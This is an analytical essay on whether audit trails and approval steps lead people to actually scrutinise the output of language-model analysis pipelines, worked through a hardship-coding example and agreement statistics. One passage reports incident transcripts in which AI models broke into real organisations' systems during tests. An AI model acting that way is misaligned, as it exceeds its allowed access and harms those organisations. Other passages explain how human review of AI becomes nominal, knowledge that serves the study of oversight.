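# Do audit trails make people scrutinise automated analysis? Passive and active transparency in human oversight

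## What an analysis pipeline records and what scrutiny requires

Human oversight of automated analysis means that people check a computer system's conclusions and correct them where necessary. The system is often an analysis pipeline, a sequence of automated steps that turns raw material such as interviews, insurance claims or case files into labels, scores or recommendations. Many pipelines now rely on a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, and can store every instruction the model received and every answer it gave. These records, together with the names of the people who approved the results, form the pipeline's audit trail. An audit trail lets people inspect a decision, but whether they do so is an empirical question.

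Suppose a research team has cut a set of interviews into 10,000 segments and wants to know in how many of them the speaker reports financial hardship. A language model answers yes or no for each segment. It gets 400 of them wrong, an error rate of 4 per cent, though nobody on the team knows the number or which segments they are. Checking one segment takes a minute, so checking them all would take about 167 hours, a little over four working weeks. Row 4,217 of the log looks like this:

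| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Does the speaker report that their own household lacked money for basic needs? Answer yes or no and give a reason. |
| Segment | "We always managed. It was my sister who couldn't pay the rent that winter, so her boys ate with us." |
| Raw output | Yes. The speaker describes a winter when the rent went unpaid and children had to eat elsewhere. |
| Label | Hardship: yes |
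| Justification | The speaker describes a winter when the rent went unpaid and children had to eat elsewhere. |
| Time | 3 March, 14:32 |
| Approver | R.K., 3 March, 16:05 |

The label is wrong because the unpaid rent was the sister's. The justification, the model's written reason for its decision, describes the events correctly but omits whose rent it was. R.K. approved the whole run with one click, so all 10,000 rows carry the same initials and the same minute. The team also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 between two runs of the same prompt. Kappa measures how often two coders or two runs give the same label, corrected for chance, and it is calculated for the run as a whole rather than for each row.

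Real pipelines keep rows much like this. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026), a model coded Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s. It had to justify every code in writing, and a table linked each code and its justification to the interview segment they came from. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes also recording the model's version and settings, and a trace of human edits that separates the model's text from the authors' final decisions. Jeldtoft and Yousef define auditability as the ability to document and critically assess how a pipeline generates its outputs. Software can document this, but someone still has to assess it.

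### Five terms, tried on the example

A pipeline offers passive transparency when it records information and makes it available, but nothing in the workflow requires anyone to use it. Examples include the log on the team's shared drive, a dashboard that displays each justification beside its label, and an automatic email to R.K. with a link to the log. R.K. can ignore all three and still approve the run. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) call their own logging tool "passive" in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, because a researcher can finish with a complete trail without having read any of the justifications.

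With active transparency, the workflow shows a reviewer chosen information at a set point and requires a response to it. For example, the team could make the pipeline stop before it counts the labels, show R.K. the segment in row 4,217 beside the question about the speaker's own household, and withhold the count until R.K. answers. A box with the words "I have reviewed these results" and an OK button would not qualify, because clicking OK is not a response to any particular piece of information.

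A reviewer scrutinises a decision by comparing it and its justification with the source material, in a way that could change the decision. R.K. scrutinises row 4,217 by reading what the speaker said about the sister and checking whether the label fits. Reading only the justification, however carefully, does not count, because the justification seems plausible until someone compares it with the segment. Scrutiny does not have to end in a correction, and for 9,600 of the rows a competent check ends in agreement.

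Active transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for scrutiny. A conscientious reviewer may spend weeks working through a passive log, and a tired one may answer yes to every question on an active screen. Researchers therefore have to measure whether requiring a response leads to more scrutiny, because the definitions don't settle the question.

Nominal review is a recorded approval given without scrutiny. If R.K. clicked after looking only at the kappa, all 10,000 approvals are nominal. If R.K. first compared 100 random rows with their segments, R.K. scrutinised 100 decisions, probably saw about four of the errors, and gave the other 9,900 rows nominal review. The approver column is the same in both cases. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, makes a similar distinction between ceremonial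 review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. The literature it surveys contains repeated warnings that review turns into sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently enough. The related term "fictional human oversight" comes from *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) and covers arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Nominal review describes a single approval rather than an arrangement, and a reviewer with plenty of time and expertise can still give it.

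A decision point is a step at which a human judgement can still change what the pipeline does or reports. The hardship team reaches one when it words the prompt, another if it looks at a trial batch, and another after the labels are produced but before the count goes into a report. Catching errors at the early points can take little work. If many of the 400 mistakes come from speakers describing a relative's troubles, a reviewer who notices the pattern in a trial batch of fifty can reword the prompt and prevent most of them. Clicking in the approver column after publication does not change what readers see.

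In freedom-of-information law, "active" and "passive" transparency have different meanings from the ones used here. Brazil's *Presidential Decree 7724* (2012) has a chapter on active transparency, which requires public bodies to publish information without being asked, and one on passive transparency, which governs how they answer requests. *TAPAS* (2025), a paper on assessing government transparency, makes the same division. A ministry that posted all 10,000 rows on its website would be actively transparent in this legal sense, but for the purposes of review the transparency would remain passive, because no reviewer would have to do anything with the rows. The contrast between nominal and effective transparency in David Heald's chapter *Varieties of Transparency* is closer to the distinction used here.

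### From a record to scrutiny

Scrutiny of row 4,217 requires that the record exists, that someone opens it, understands it and compares it with the source, and that the comparison can change the decision. If any of these conditions fails, the error stays in place, even if the log is complete.

A log may have an entry in every field and still lack the fact a reviewer needs. If the software had cut the interview a few words later, the segment might have begun at "couldn't pay the rent that winter", and nobody could have told from the row whose rent it was. Jeldtoft and Yousef kept two consecutive question-and-answer pairs in each segment partly to avoid losing context in this way. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, analyses the same kind of gap for questions that a court or regulator might ask. In Janssen's account, a bare log records that an action occurred, when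 it occurred and whether the system permitted it. Those entries don't show whether a human could have intervened, since that depends on whether the person had the authority and enough time at the moment of decision. Protecting the log against tampering does not supply the missing fact. The summary card that Binkyte and colleagues propose for AI-assisted papers has a line for human oversight. In their example, the authors declare that they verified all interpretations, claims and references, and a reader has to trust that declaration.

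Scrutiny also requires someone to open the record. R.K. has little reason to check row 4,217, because it looks like its neighbours, no error message marks it, and kappa is 0.95. One participant in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of people who build systems out of several cooperating language models, said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something does not go as expected. A wrong label that causes no visible trouble would not prompt them to do so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more serious case. The AI company had transcripts, dating from as early as April, of its models breaking into real organisations' systems during tests, but found them only in July, after another company's disclosure prompted a search.

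A reviewer who opens the row may not understand it. R.K. may be unsure whether the team counts hardship in the wider family, and the answer is in the prompt, which R.K. may never have seen. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, report that designers and analysts without training in machine learning can find standard model documentation too technical and too long. That evidence concerns descriptions of whole models, and a single row about a sister's rent is easier to read, though 10,000 rows of prompts and raw output may not be. Liao and Wortman Vaughan borrow the phrase "seeing without knowing" for disclosure that doesn't help people do what they came to do.

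Of the steps in a review, comparison with the source is the one most easily replaced by reading the justification, which is shorter than the segment and written to be read. The justification may not describe how the model reached its decision, and in row 4,217 it summarises events accurately but supports the wrong label. *Computational KJ-Hō* (Ban, 2026) proposes a way to analyse consumer interviews with little human involvement between setting the objective and judging the output. It warns that supervision turns into "blind approval" if the analyst cannot confirm the reasoning behind an insight, and it recommends linking every element of an insight to the consumers' own words. Such links would help R.K. find a segment faster, which matters when the check takes only a minute. But an analyst can approve an insight without following any of its links, and this concept paper has no data on how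 often analysts would follow them.

The last condition is that the comparison can still change the result. Suppose the pipeline had already sent its count to the report at 15:50, and R.K.'s approval at 16:05 wrote only to the log. R.K. could have read every segment and rejected row 4,217, and the published number would not have changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this failure in software agents, where an approval step may record only that someone clicked, even though the click could not alter the action that followed. It recommends tracing a proposed action from approval to its lasting effect, checking that a rejection blocks every path and that an edited action needs fresh approval. The author's own approval queue failed this test. A quick equivalent for the hardship study is to reject one "yes" row and see whether the reported count falls by one. Liao and Wortman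 Vaughan relay a related warning from other scholars that transparency without any means of acting on it can give people a false sense of agency.

Scrutiny depends partly on the reviewer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a conceptual analysis, argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power here is the ability to change the decision, and epistemic access is the ability to inspect and understand what bears on it. Self-control and fitting intentions concern R.K.'s state of mind, and the log has no field for either. A reviewer facing an unmanageable queue may have no real chance to deliberate, and one who only wants to be finished will not look for the sister in the segment.

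### What logs are for apart from live review

Passive transparency can be enough for several uses of a log, because these uses require only that the record be available when someone has a reason to open it.

Another team can use the recorded prompt, model version and settings to rerun the hardship analysis. Binkyte and colleagues expect the results to match only approximately, because a language model can give different outputs to the same input and the companies that own many models restrict access to their internals. They also acknowledge that only a study with human participants could establish whether records like theirs help people who review scientific papers.

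Researchers use the log more intensively when they debug. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) sets out a procedure for auditing a codebook, the written definitions that a human or machine coder uses to assign categories. Researchers find the categories where the model makes errors, work out the cause, revise the faulty definitions one after another, and test each version on data they had set aside. They keep the model and its settings fixed so that they can attribute any change in performance to the codebook. When errors come from the model itself or from inconsistent human labels, they document them and leave the definitions unchanged. People who work this way compare individual decisions with the source and can change the pipeline, but they examine a development sample and may not check any of the 10,000 rows of the final run.

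Logs also make later investigation possible. Once Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts from 141,006 test runs, it identified the three incidents by the next day. In September 2026, it reported that it had missed a set of transcripts and that a fourth incident, from January, had come to light in August. Investigation can also come too late. An investigator could find all 400 wrong labels next year, but by then a charity might have used the count to set its budget.

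People affected by a decision can use the record to contest it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan include contesting a model's decisions among the goals for which people seek explanations, and note that people may need transparency to understand their options for recourse. If the 10,000 segments were applications for hardship payments, a refused applicant could point to the row and the sentence the model misread. Unlike R.K., the applicant would have a stake in that particular row and first-hand knowledge of the truth. Appeals would not correct payments granted by mistake, because the people who received them would have no reason to appeal.

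### What different kinds of evidence can test

The approver column does not show whether R.K. scrutinised anything, because a correctly labelled row has the same entry whether R.K. compared it carefully or clicked without looking. Other evidence is needed to tell the two apart.

Theory can explain why a reviewer who would come across one error every 25 minutes might stop checking, but not how many reviewers do. Statistical analysis can show what a kappa of 0.95 implies about the 400 errors, but not whether anyone read the rows. In studies of justifications, researchers can alter a model's input and check whether its stated reasons change accordingly, which bears on how much R.K. could learn from reading those reasons.

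Experiments address the central question most directly. A researcher who knows which labels are wrong can measure overreliance, meaning how often people accept a wrong output, and can show justifications to some reviewers but not others. The same method can test a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a case before they proceed, such as recording their own answer first. The weakness of these experiments is their lack of realism. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. Chaturvedi and colleagues likewise found that researchers had evaluated oversight mostly under simulated conditions and had rarely measured override rates, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, in deployed systems.

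Records from deployed systems show review under real conditions, but usually without a known right answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests several indicators that would reveal failed review. An organisation can compare the median review time with the time available for each decision, count how many seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real cases) reviewers catch, and compare the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If R.K. changes none of the 10,000 labels while an independent check puts the error rate at 4 per cent, R.K.'s review is not catching errors. An override rate of exactly 4 per cent would not prove that the review worked, because R.K. might have changed 400 correct labels.

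Laws and auditing standards set out what an organisation must show to claim that a review took place, which may be much less than scrutiny. Published workflow designs show that someone can build a checkpoint, but only a trial with reviewers can establish what people do when they reach it. Janssen has planned a trial of the records themselves, in which three panels of experts judge the same cases, the first from a bare log and the others from records that add how events relate and what legal category they fall under. The July 2026 report fixes the protocol but gives no results.

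## Theoretical reasons why a record may go unread

R.K., the reviewer in the hardship study, could compare any of the 10,000 labels with its interview segment in a minute. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have given different reasons why someone in R.K.'s position might not check. Psychologists have also given a reason why R.K. might check if someone well informed is going to ask about the decisions. Many of these ideas are older than language models and were developed for control rooms, schools and public-sector audits.

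### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A check benefits the reviewer only if the label is wrong, the reviewer notices the mistake, and the mistake would otherwise have cost the reviewer something. Someone who weighs that benefit against the effort will check a row when

q × s × L > c

where q is the chance that the label is wrong, s is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss the reviewer would personally bear from a missed error, and c is the cost of the check. In the hardship study q is 0.04 and c is one minute. If R.K. notices four errors in five, s is 0.8, and L must exceed 1 / (0.04 × 0.8), or about 31 minutes. That is also the average time R.K. would spend checking for each error caught.

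L can be small because a wrong label mostly hurts other people. Suppose R.K. would have to spend a working day on corrections if a missed error were traced to R.K., and the chance of that is one in twenty. L is then 24 minutes, and R.K. approves the row unread. If the chance rises to one in ten, L is 48 minutes and the check is worth doing. A charity that relies on the count may lose far more, but R.K. doesn't include that loss when deciding whether to check.

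Better models give people even less reason to check. If a model gets 0.4 per cent of rows wrong, L would have to exceed five hours for checking a row to be worthwhile, and at 0.04 per cent it would have to exceed 52 hours. These thresholds assume that every row looks equally risky. If 300 of the 400 errors fell among 1,000 segments that mention relatives, checking one of those segments would be worthwhile once L passed about four minutes.

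An audit trail lowers c if it puts the segment beside the label, and raises L if the approver's initials make tracing more likely. But a fluent justification may lead R.K. to underestimate q, and it offers a quick substitute for checking. Suppose reading the justification alone takes six seconds and exposes one error in fifty. Reading it would then be worthwhile only if L exceeded 125 minutes, a higher threshold than for the full check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes shallow review as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who intends to be careful.

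Reviewers also choose how long to look for errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search by someone who takes into account all the time lost to a missed error. The reviewer stops once another minute of looking would save less than a minute. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, a missed error wastes D minutes and a repair takes R minutes, the reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to κ / (D − R). With κ = 5, D = 600 and R = 10, that chance is 0.85 per cent.

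It follows that the rate of missed errors does not depend on how good the AI is. Whether 30 per cent or 3 per cent of the AI's drafts are wrong, 0.85 per cent still contain errors after review, because the reviewer spends less time on the better drafts. A better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking. The finding that the rate stays exactly constant depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors. A more robust result is that a reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy works faster and misses at least as many errors.

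Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave a tenth of the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. The prompt also stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the result does not show that people make the same calculation.

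An employer could try to raise L by paying for accuracy. A bonus for every correct row would motivate R.K. to check only because checking would correct 3.2 per cent of rows, so the bonus would have to exceed 31 minutes' pay per row. About 9,920 rows would earn it, so the team would pay for more than 5,000 hours to get 167 hours of checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes this problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay depends only on measured accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, even with random spot checks.

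Their remedy is to plant errors and reward people for correcting them. If the team put wrong labels in 5 per cent of rows and paid R.K. 25 minutes' wages for each one corrected, checking would break even however good the model was. R.K. would correct about 400 of the 500 planted errors, at a cost of 167 hours' pay. This works only if R.K. cannot tell the planted errors from the rest. The proof also assumes that pay cannot fall below zero, and it does not cover fines, dismissal or a damaged reputation. An employer may be able to raise L more cheaply that way.

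A reviewer who wants to check the record may not have time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review becomes nominal when checking every item would persistently take longer than the time available. In one eight-hour day, R.K. could check 480 rows, catch about 15 errors and miss the other 385. The team would learn only of those 15, so less review would also produce fewer reports of error. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions reduced their hours per application then searched less and granted more patents, which were of lower average validity. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling that capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns fields where anyone may submit material and AI helps them submit more, whereas the hardship team can avoid the problem by coding fewer interviews.

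Leaving rows unchecked may also be the right decision. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a formal model in which people make less effort as the AI improves, so a firm has to trade the quality of the AI against the attention of its staff. In reply, Collins asks in *Human-AI collaboration* whether the human and the AI together might do better if the human paid no attention. In the simplest model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), an organisation should review everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of review, and nothing otherwise. Partial review can be best when errors spread from one action to the next. These arguments can justify a decision not to review, but they don't justify recording a review that never happened.

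People may not make the comparison. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people reduced their effort when an AI's prediction was confident, as the cost model implies. But they also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. A reviewer who behaves this way might change correct labels as well as leave wrong ones unchanged.

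### Attention to a system that usually works

The cost model assumes that R.K. could check carefully if it were worthwhile. Psychological research on automation gives reason to doubt this. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where a computer controlled the process and a person watched for faults. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, including monitoring. Yet vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time, and their skills decline through disuse, so they are out of practice when they must take over in an emergency.

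Plant managers tried to prevent inattention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The same could happen if a review screen made R.K. copy the label into a box. Bainbridge also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors could have the same effect on R.K., although some distrust may be useful in a review task.

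In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. They concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. If R.K. has a paper to write and interviews to schedule, those tasks will stop without R.K.'s attention, while the pipeline will carry on. On this account, R.K. may neglect the log without acting in bad faith or deciding that checking isn't worth the time.

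Looking rarely at a reliable system can be a sensible use of attention, so a researcher cannot infer complacency from low monitoring without a standard for how often a well-informed person would look. The evidence from control rooms also applies imperfectly to stored records. A plant operator who looks away can miss a signal, whereas R.K. can take a break every twenty minutes and return to row 4,217 the next day. The half-hour limit therefore does not rule out careful review of a log, although 167 hours amounts to more than 300 half-hour sessions. Experiments on error detection can test whether reviewers who do look miss rare mistakes.

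Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an overseer needs awareness of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and they cite research linking extended use of automated systems to a decline in each. They add that agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them, and that repeated requests for permission lead users to approve without paying attention.

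Developers often train and evaluate models on people's approval, which could create a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries and make scrutiny even less likely. In the hardship study, a developer might use R.K.'s 10,000 approvals as evidence that the justifications were good.

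Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and richer audit logs are necessary but won't solve the problem, because reading an explanation draws on the same abilities that prolonged use of the system weakens. Explanations can also be wrong, or can anchor reviewers who haven't yet formed their own opinion. Better tools don't shorten a shift or give an overseer expertise, so Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

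Another objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The argument is therefore stronger for live agents than for a finished table of labels, which R.K. can read at any speed. The claim about lost skill could still apply to the hardship team. If nobody there codes interviews by hand any more, fewer people will recognise a borderline case like the sister's rent. However, this is a position paper, and part of its evidence is indirect, such as users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Nobody has yet shown the full feedback loop in a deployed system.

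### Review as something to display

The theories so far explain why an individual might not look. Sociologists have asked why an organisation would keep a review procedure that finds little. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations depend on outsiders for money and approval, and that outsiders judge them partly by whether they have the procedures expected of a proper organisation. Those procedures often interfere with daily work, but organisations can keep both by separating them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The procedure stays on paper, the work continues as before, and everybody avoids inspecting the work closely enough to expose the gap.

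A team might add the approver column because a funder requires human review of AI-coded data. Scrutinising all 10,000 segments would take R.K. four weeks, but the deadline is Friday. R.K. can meet both the requirement and the deadline by approving everything with one click. This isn't strictly a lie, and no one has a reason to ask how R.K. read all the segments in an afternoon.

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, applied similar reasoning to auditing, which had spread from company accounts into schools, hospitals and other public services. People came to demand more assurance from audits than auditors could provide. Auditors often responded by examining an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and organisations responded by making their activities easier to audit. An auditor who took this approach to the hardship study would confirm that the pipeline has an approval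 step and that the approver column is full, and so would pass row 4,217.

Critics objected that Power's argument centred on the United Kingdom, drew on cases selected because they already displayed the effect, and lacked a mechanism to explain why audit keeps expanding. Power takes up all three criticisms in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024). The selection of cases matters most here, because we cannot estimate what share of audits are empty from a collection of empty ones. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) proposes that the audit trail itself is the mechanism, because people who produce auditable accounts become disposed to keep producing them. Power adds that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may enhance them. The habit of keeping a trail could make R.K. more careful or just better at filling in columns.

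*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Ben Green argues that empirical research suggests people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, since a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. Responsibility for a bad decision can then shift from the officials who chose the system to the front-line reviewer.

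Human review could still work under better conditions. A reviewer who fails when given an afternoon to check 10,000 rows might succeed with a week to check 200. Green's proposal allows for this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Green's criticism therefore applies to untested oversight, and one way to answer it would be to test R.K.'s review with known errors.

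### Seeing a record and knowing what it means

Even a reviewer who reads the whole log may learn too little from it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan borrowed the phrase "seeing without knowing" from the title of a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford. The article describes an ideal of transparency in which observing a system leads to understanding it, and understanding leads to control. Ananny and Crawford argue that each step can fail. An outsider may see a system's components without understanding how people use them. An organisation can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. The system may have changed by the time anyone looks, and disclosure accomplishes little if no one has the power to act on it. They recommend studying how people, software and institutions work together, which nobody can observe by looking only inside the software.

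The criticism applies more to the whole pipeline than to a single row. A reader who sees a row's segment and question together comes close to knowing whether the label is right. But R.K. could read every row and still not know why the team excluded the wider family from its definition of hardship, or which passages the software discarded before they reached the model.

### Expecting to answer for a decision

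A log could affect R.K. before anybody opens it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone else. People generally want to avoid looking foolish, and when they know what the audience thinks, the easiest way is to agree with it. When they have already committed to a decision, they put their effort into defending it. But when they have not yet decided and do not know the audience's opinion, they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before someone else finds them.

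Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached their decision, and entitled to ask about it.

R.K.'s initials in the approver column satisfy few of these conditions. R.K. does not know who, if anyone, will read them, and knows that the team wants the paper finished. Before R.K. starts, the team could instead announce that a colleague who knows the interviews will later choose some rows and ask how R.K. decided each one. The announcement raises L in the cost model. It might also change how R.K. thinks about a row, which the model does not describe.

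The colleague would not have to read much. If R.K. checked nothing, a colleague who examined 100 random rows and missed no errors would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one, and would find about four on average. If R.K. checked every row and caught four errors in five, the colleague would find 0.8 on average. A small sample can thus reveal that a reviewer checked nothing, though it gives R.K. little reason to worry about any particular row. The sample also becomes less informative as models improve. At an error rate of 0.4 per cent, a reviewer who checked nothing would have about a two-in-three chance of passing the same examination. Asking R.K. how he or she decided would still help, because someone who never read the segment would struggle to answer.

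The theory is incomplete because the colleague also has a deadline and may prefer to trust the log. Someone must give the colleague a reason to examine it, and R.K. must believe that the colleague will. Extra thought also helps only with mistakes that come from carelessness. If R.K. wrongly believes that a sister's poverty counts as hardship, R.K. may think harder about row 4,217 and produce a better defence of the wrong label. Experiments with accountable reviewers can test how far the effect extends to automated advice.

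### What would tell the theories apart

If R.K. changed almost no labels, that would fit every explanation of neglect given here. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one condition of the review and see whether people catch more errors.

| Theory | Scrutiny should increase when | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Checks become cheaper, errors seem more common, or the reviewer bears more of the loss | Reviewers check just as much after learning that errors have become much rarer |
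| Complacency | Fewer tasks compete for the reviewer's attention | Busy reviewers keep monitoring as closely as a well-informed person would through long runs of correct output |
| Ritual and decoupling | Outsiders examine the substance of reviews | A sign-off requirement that no one enforces leads reviewers to correct more wrong labels |
| Limits of seeing | Reviewers gain context and the power to act | Fuller logs help equally when reviewers lack both |
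| Skill loss through oversight | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | Reviewers who have relied on AI for years catch as many errors as those who still practise |
| Accountability | Reviewers know in advance that an informed person with unknown views will question their reasoning | The same warning makes no difference to how carefully they check |

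## What agreement statistics say about individual decisions

The kappa of 0.95 between the two runs shows only that the model repeats its answers, because both runs came from the same model. The hardship team could cite this figure to defend R.K.'s single click, and a team that trusts it may see little point in reading 10,000 rows. To find out how often the answers are wrong, someone has to code some segments without the model's help and compare those labels with the model's.

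### Kappa on the hardship study

Suppose a colleague reads 1,000 randomly chosen segments and labels them without seeing the model's answers.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human: no | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 960 segments, or 96 per cent. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. Hardship is rare here, so two coders who each said yes to a random tenth of the segments would still agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

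κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement. Pe is the share we would expect if each coder kept the same proportions of yes and no but assigned the labels at random. Both would then say yes to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of segments and no to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, so Pe is 0.82. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, 0.78 counts as "substantial".

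If the colleague is right throughout, a fifth of the model's yes labels are wrong. In the full data, that is about 200 of the 1,000 yes labels, and the model also missed about 200 segments that report hardship. Nobody can work out from kappa which rows these are, because the formula uses only the totals in the table. If the model had labelled row 4,217 correctly and made the same mistake on row 4,218 instead, kappa would be identical.

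The team's headline number is still correct because the false alarms and misses cancel out. The model gave 1,000 positive labels, and there are 1,000 true cases. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a real example. A small open model called Zephyr labelled 43.0 per cent of 500 tweets as hate speech, exactly the share in the human labels. Yet it missed 31.6 per cent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 per cent of the harmless ones, or 68 mistakes in each direction. Kappa for those figures is about 0.45, so calculating it would have revealed the problem to a researcher who had checked only the total.

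Kappa also depends on how common the label is. With the same 40 disagreements in 1,000 segments, split equally between wrong yes labels and wrong no labels, kappa would be 0.92 if half the segments reported hardship and 0.31 if only 3 per cent did. In the second case, two-thirds of the yes labels would be wrong, although agreement would still be 96 per cent. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study in which a language model judged social bias in conversations, reports 79 per cent agreement with the majority of human annotators but a kappa of 0.31. It warns that kappa can be unreliable when some labels are much more common than others. Publishing the full table of yes and no labels lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

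Two raters can agree on most cases and still have a kappa of zero. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tested a program that decides whether a new version of a marketing chatbot is fit for release. Two people judged 60 of the chatbot's responses without seeing the program's verdicts. The program had passed 40 of them and failed 20. The second evaluator agreed with the program on 63.3 per cent of cases, and kappa was 0.000. Those figures imply that this evaluator accepted 36 of the 40 responses that had passed and 18 of the 20 that had failed. Both shares are 90 per cent, so knowing the program's verdict would not have helped anyone predict the evaluator's.

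Someone who accepted nine responses in ten at random would be expected to score the same. But this evaluator was probably not guessing, because the two people agreed on 83.3 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.359. The program had failed 16 responses for arriving too slowly and 4 for errors in internal routing or measurement, and a person reading the text could see neither fault. A low kappa can therefore mean that two judges were assessing different things. Maiorano also had a language model judge the responses. It also agreed with the program on 63.3 per cent of cases, but its kappa was 0.132 because it accepted fewer responses, which lowered the agreement expected by chance.

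### What a log may mean by reliability

A log entry of "reliability: κ = 0.95" may refer to agreement between two runs of a model, between a model and a person, or between two people. The hardship team's figure compares two runs. If each run labels a tenth of the 10,000 segments "yes", a kappa of 0.95 means that the runs differ on about 90 segments. Because the label is yes or no, exactly one run is wrong on each of those. If each run makes 400 mistakes, 45 of them fall among the 90 segments. The other 355 occur in both runs, so comparing the runs doesn't reveal nearly nine-tenths of each run's mistakes.

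Lu and colleagues tested QualAnalyzer, their tool for coding text in a spreadsheet, and found that consistent runs could still differ from human coding. In one case study, the model GPT-5.2 scored school essays twice from the same prompt. They took the high consistency between the two sets of scores as evidence of a stable scoring instrument, but they give no figure for how closely the scores matched those of the human raters. In the second case study, the model coded 23 interview transcripts about data curation for three topics, again twice. The runs agreed perfectly on whether each topic was present (κ = 1.000), although with so few transcripts a true disagreement rate of up to 12 per cent could plausibly have produced the same result. The model's counts of how often each topic came up differed from the codebook published with the original study.

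| Topic | Transcripts with the topic: model | Codebook | Mentions: model, two runs | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and metadata | 10 | 9 | 17–19 | 11 |
| Ethics review boards | 21 | 22 | 43–44 | 33 |
| Consent | 15 | 15 | 40–41 | 28 |

The model found more mentions in 23 transcripts than the original study found in 30. Its two runs never differed by more than one mention in any transcript, so random variation between runs does not explain the gap. The model may have counted passages that don't belong, split one long discussion into several mentions, or found mentions that the original coder overlooked.

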